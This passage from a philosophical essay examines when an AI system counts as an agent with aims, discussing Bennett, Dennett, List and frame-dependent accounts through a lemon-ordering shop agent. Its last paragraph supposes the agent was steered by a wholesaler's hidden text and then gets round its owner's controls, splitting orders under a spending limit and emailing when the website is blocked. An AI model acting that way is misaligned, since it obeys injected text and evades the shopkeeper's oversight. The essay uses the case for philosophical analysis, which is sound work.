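Bennett says that nobody now believes the first answer. The appeal to ignorance is only a stopgap, and the appeal to free choice would also admit thermostats. He finds both appeals in Dennett's writings and thinks Dennett should rely on the pattern instead. Under Bennett's unity condition, explaining behavior by beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common.

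Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. We can describe everything it does in one sentence about a stimulus and a movement, so we don't need to say that it wants food. A dog that chases a rabbit, digs for it and waits outside its burrow makes very different movements in response to very different sights and smells, but each time it does something likely to get it food. An observer can predict that the dog will go after the next rabbit without knowing how. Bennett also allows for mistakes. An animal may snap at bark that looks like a fly, because its situation resembles those in which snapping would get it a meal.

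The shop's agent might be like the sea creature. If it contains an instruction to order 300 lemons on the first Monday in February, that instruction fully explains the order. But suppose it buys bottled juice when fresh lemons are sold out, orders none in a year when the shop is closed for repairs, and orders early when it reads that lorry drivers are planning a strike. These actions have little in common except that each makes sense for an agent trying to have enough lemons on Pancake Day. The unity condition then justifies explaining them by that aim.

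Even if the researcher knew every calculation behind these orders, the pattern would remain. She might find an internal state that becomes active whenever the agent prepares for a busy day. But she could recognise the state as a preparation for busy days only by relating it to what the agent was trying to achieve, so her discovery would support the explanation by reasons, not replace it. As Bennett notes, Dennett himself says that refuting an explanation by reasons takes a mechanical explanation that is "much too simple", like the line about the first Monday in February.

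This version passes the separation tests as an account of having aims. If the agent only follows the February line, people who credit it with foresight are mistaken, and they can find this out by changing the circumstances. An agent that nobody has noticed can still meet the condition, because the condition depends on how the agent behaves or would behave. The sealed thermostat doesn't meet it, even while nobody can open the box. Leila does, no matter how much the neuroscientists know.

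List's account is similar, but whether we treat a system as a chooser can still depend on what we are unable to explain. He says we may be justified in treating an AI system as a chooser if it is so complex that explaining it without mentioning choice is practically infeasible. What is feasible depends on the available tools, so better interpretability research could remove that justification. List can say that this research might show people had been wrong about the system without changing what it was, because he treats a successful explanation by reasons only as evidence of agency.

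*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the intentional stance establishes at most functional or "as-if" agency. This objection is fair against anyone who infers agency merely from the stance's usefulness, but weaker against Bennett, because the thermostat fails Bennett's condition even though people can talk about it as if it had desires. If "real" agency requires more than the right pattern of behaviour, such as consciousness, the objector needs to say what that is and why it matters for self-governance.

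### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Dennett imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict human society particle by particle, without ever needing to suppose that anybody believes or wants anything. Some AI safety researchers have concluded from this that whether a system is an agent is relative to an observer, and depends on how well that observer can predict it by treating it as one. The shop's agent could then be an agent for the shopkeeper but not for a researcher with good enough tools.

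Dennett draws a more moderate conclusion, since he thinks the Martians would be missing a pattern that is really there. If the shop's agent ordered lemons by email, by telephone and through a website, the Martians could predict every electrical signal without noticing that the three orders had anything in common. They might then be surprised that all three led to a delivery of lemons, unless they had also predicted the deliveries particle by particle. The pattern could exist even if the Martians didn't need it to make predictions.

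Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach the observer by another route. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

1. A boundary between the system and its surroundings. We could draw one around the shop's language model alone, or include its notes and the software that places its orders.
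2. A set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down is not a good candidate.
3. A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
4. A standard for which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs may or may not count.

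The third commitment rests on a known problem in machine learning. Researchers sometimes try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour by looking for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. But a function that gives zero reward for everything fits any behaviour, because all actions then score the same. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine the goal, and researchers must add some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

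In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They propose looking at how a system processes information. A simple system maps inputs directly to outputs. A more complex one also has memory, but handles what it remembers by fixed rules. They consider a system a candidate for agency only if its own activity changes its rules. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, however well it regulates the temperature.

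Their proposal has the advantage that investigators must learn more about a mechanism to apply it, whereas the opacity account makes autonomy easier to attribute when they know less. But applying the proposal still involves the choices that Abel and colleagues describe. Suppose the shop's agent writes itself a note to check the calendar before ordering. We could say that it has changed its rule for placing orders, or that it has stored information that it uses when following the same rule. The description we choose may determine whether the agent meets Kagan and colleagues' condition.

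Something can depend on a frame without depending on anyone's opinion. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Both figures are objective, and anyone who says she is moving at 50 relative to the carriage is wrong. If agency works this way, people who agree on a frame can still be mistaken about which systems are agents, and a system can be an agent in that frame without anyone noticing. The account therefore passes the separation tests as long as the frame stays fixed.

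Judging agency relative to a frame causes a problem if people may choose any frame they like. A hiker who thinks that a rolling rock wants to reach the valley could adopt a frame in which rocks have goals, and she would then be right. Abel and colleagues invite this problem by calling the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also leave open how to choose one and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a guide. Some frames can still be better than others, just as doctors who have to decide what temperature counts as a fever could reasonably pick 37.8°C or 38°C, but not 20°C. Bennett's unity condition could be one constraint on frames, and it would exclude the rock because gravity and the slope of the hill already explain everything it does.

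Even with a well-chosen frame, we learn only that a system pursues a goal. Suppose the agent bought the lemons because of the wholesaler's hidden text, not because of Pancake Day, and now keeps buying them from the wholesaler by whatever means it can find. When the shopkeeper lowers its spending limit, it splits the order into smaller ones, and when she blocks the website, it sends an email. Only an aim could unite these actions, so the agent meets the unity condition. Explaining its actions by reasons would be correct and very useful to the shopkeeper. But the aim came from the wholesaler, and she can't tell whether it has become the agent's own just from how well it explains the orders. To find out, she could start by showing the agent the hidden text and a storeroom full of rotting lemons, and seeing whether it stops buying more.
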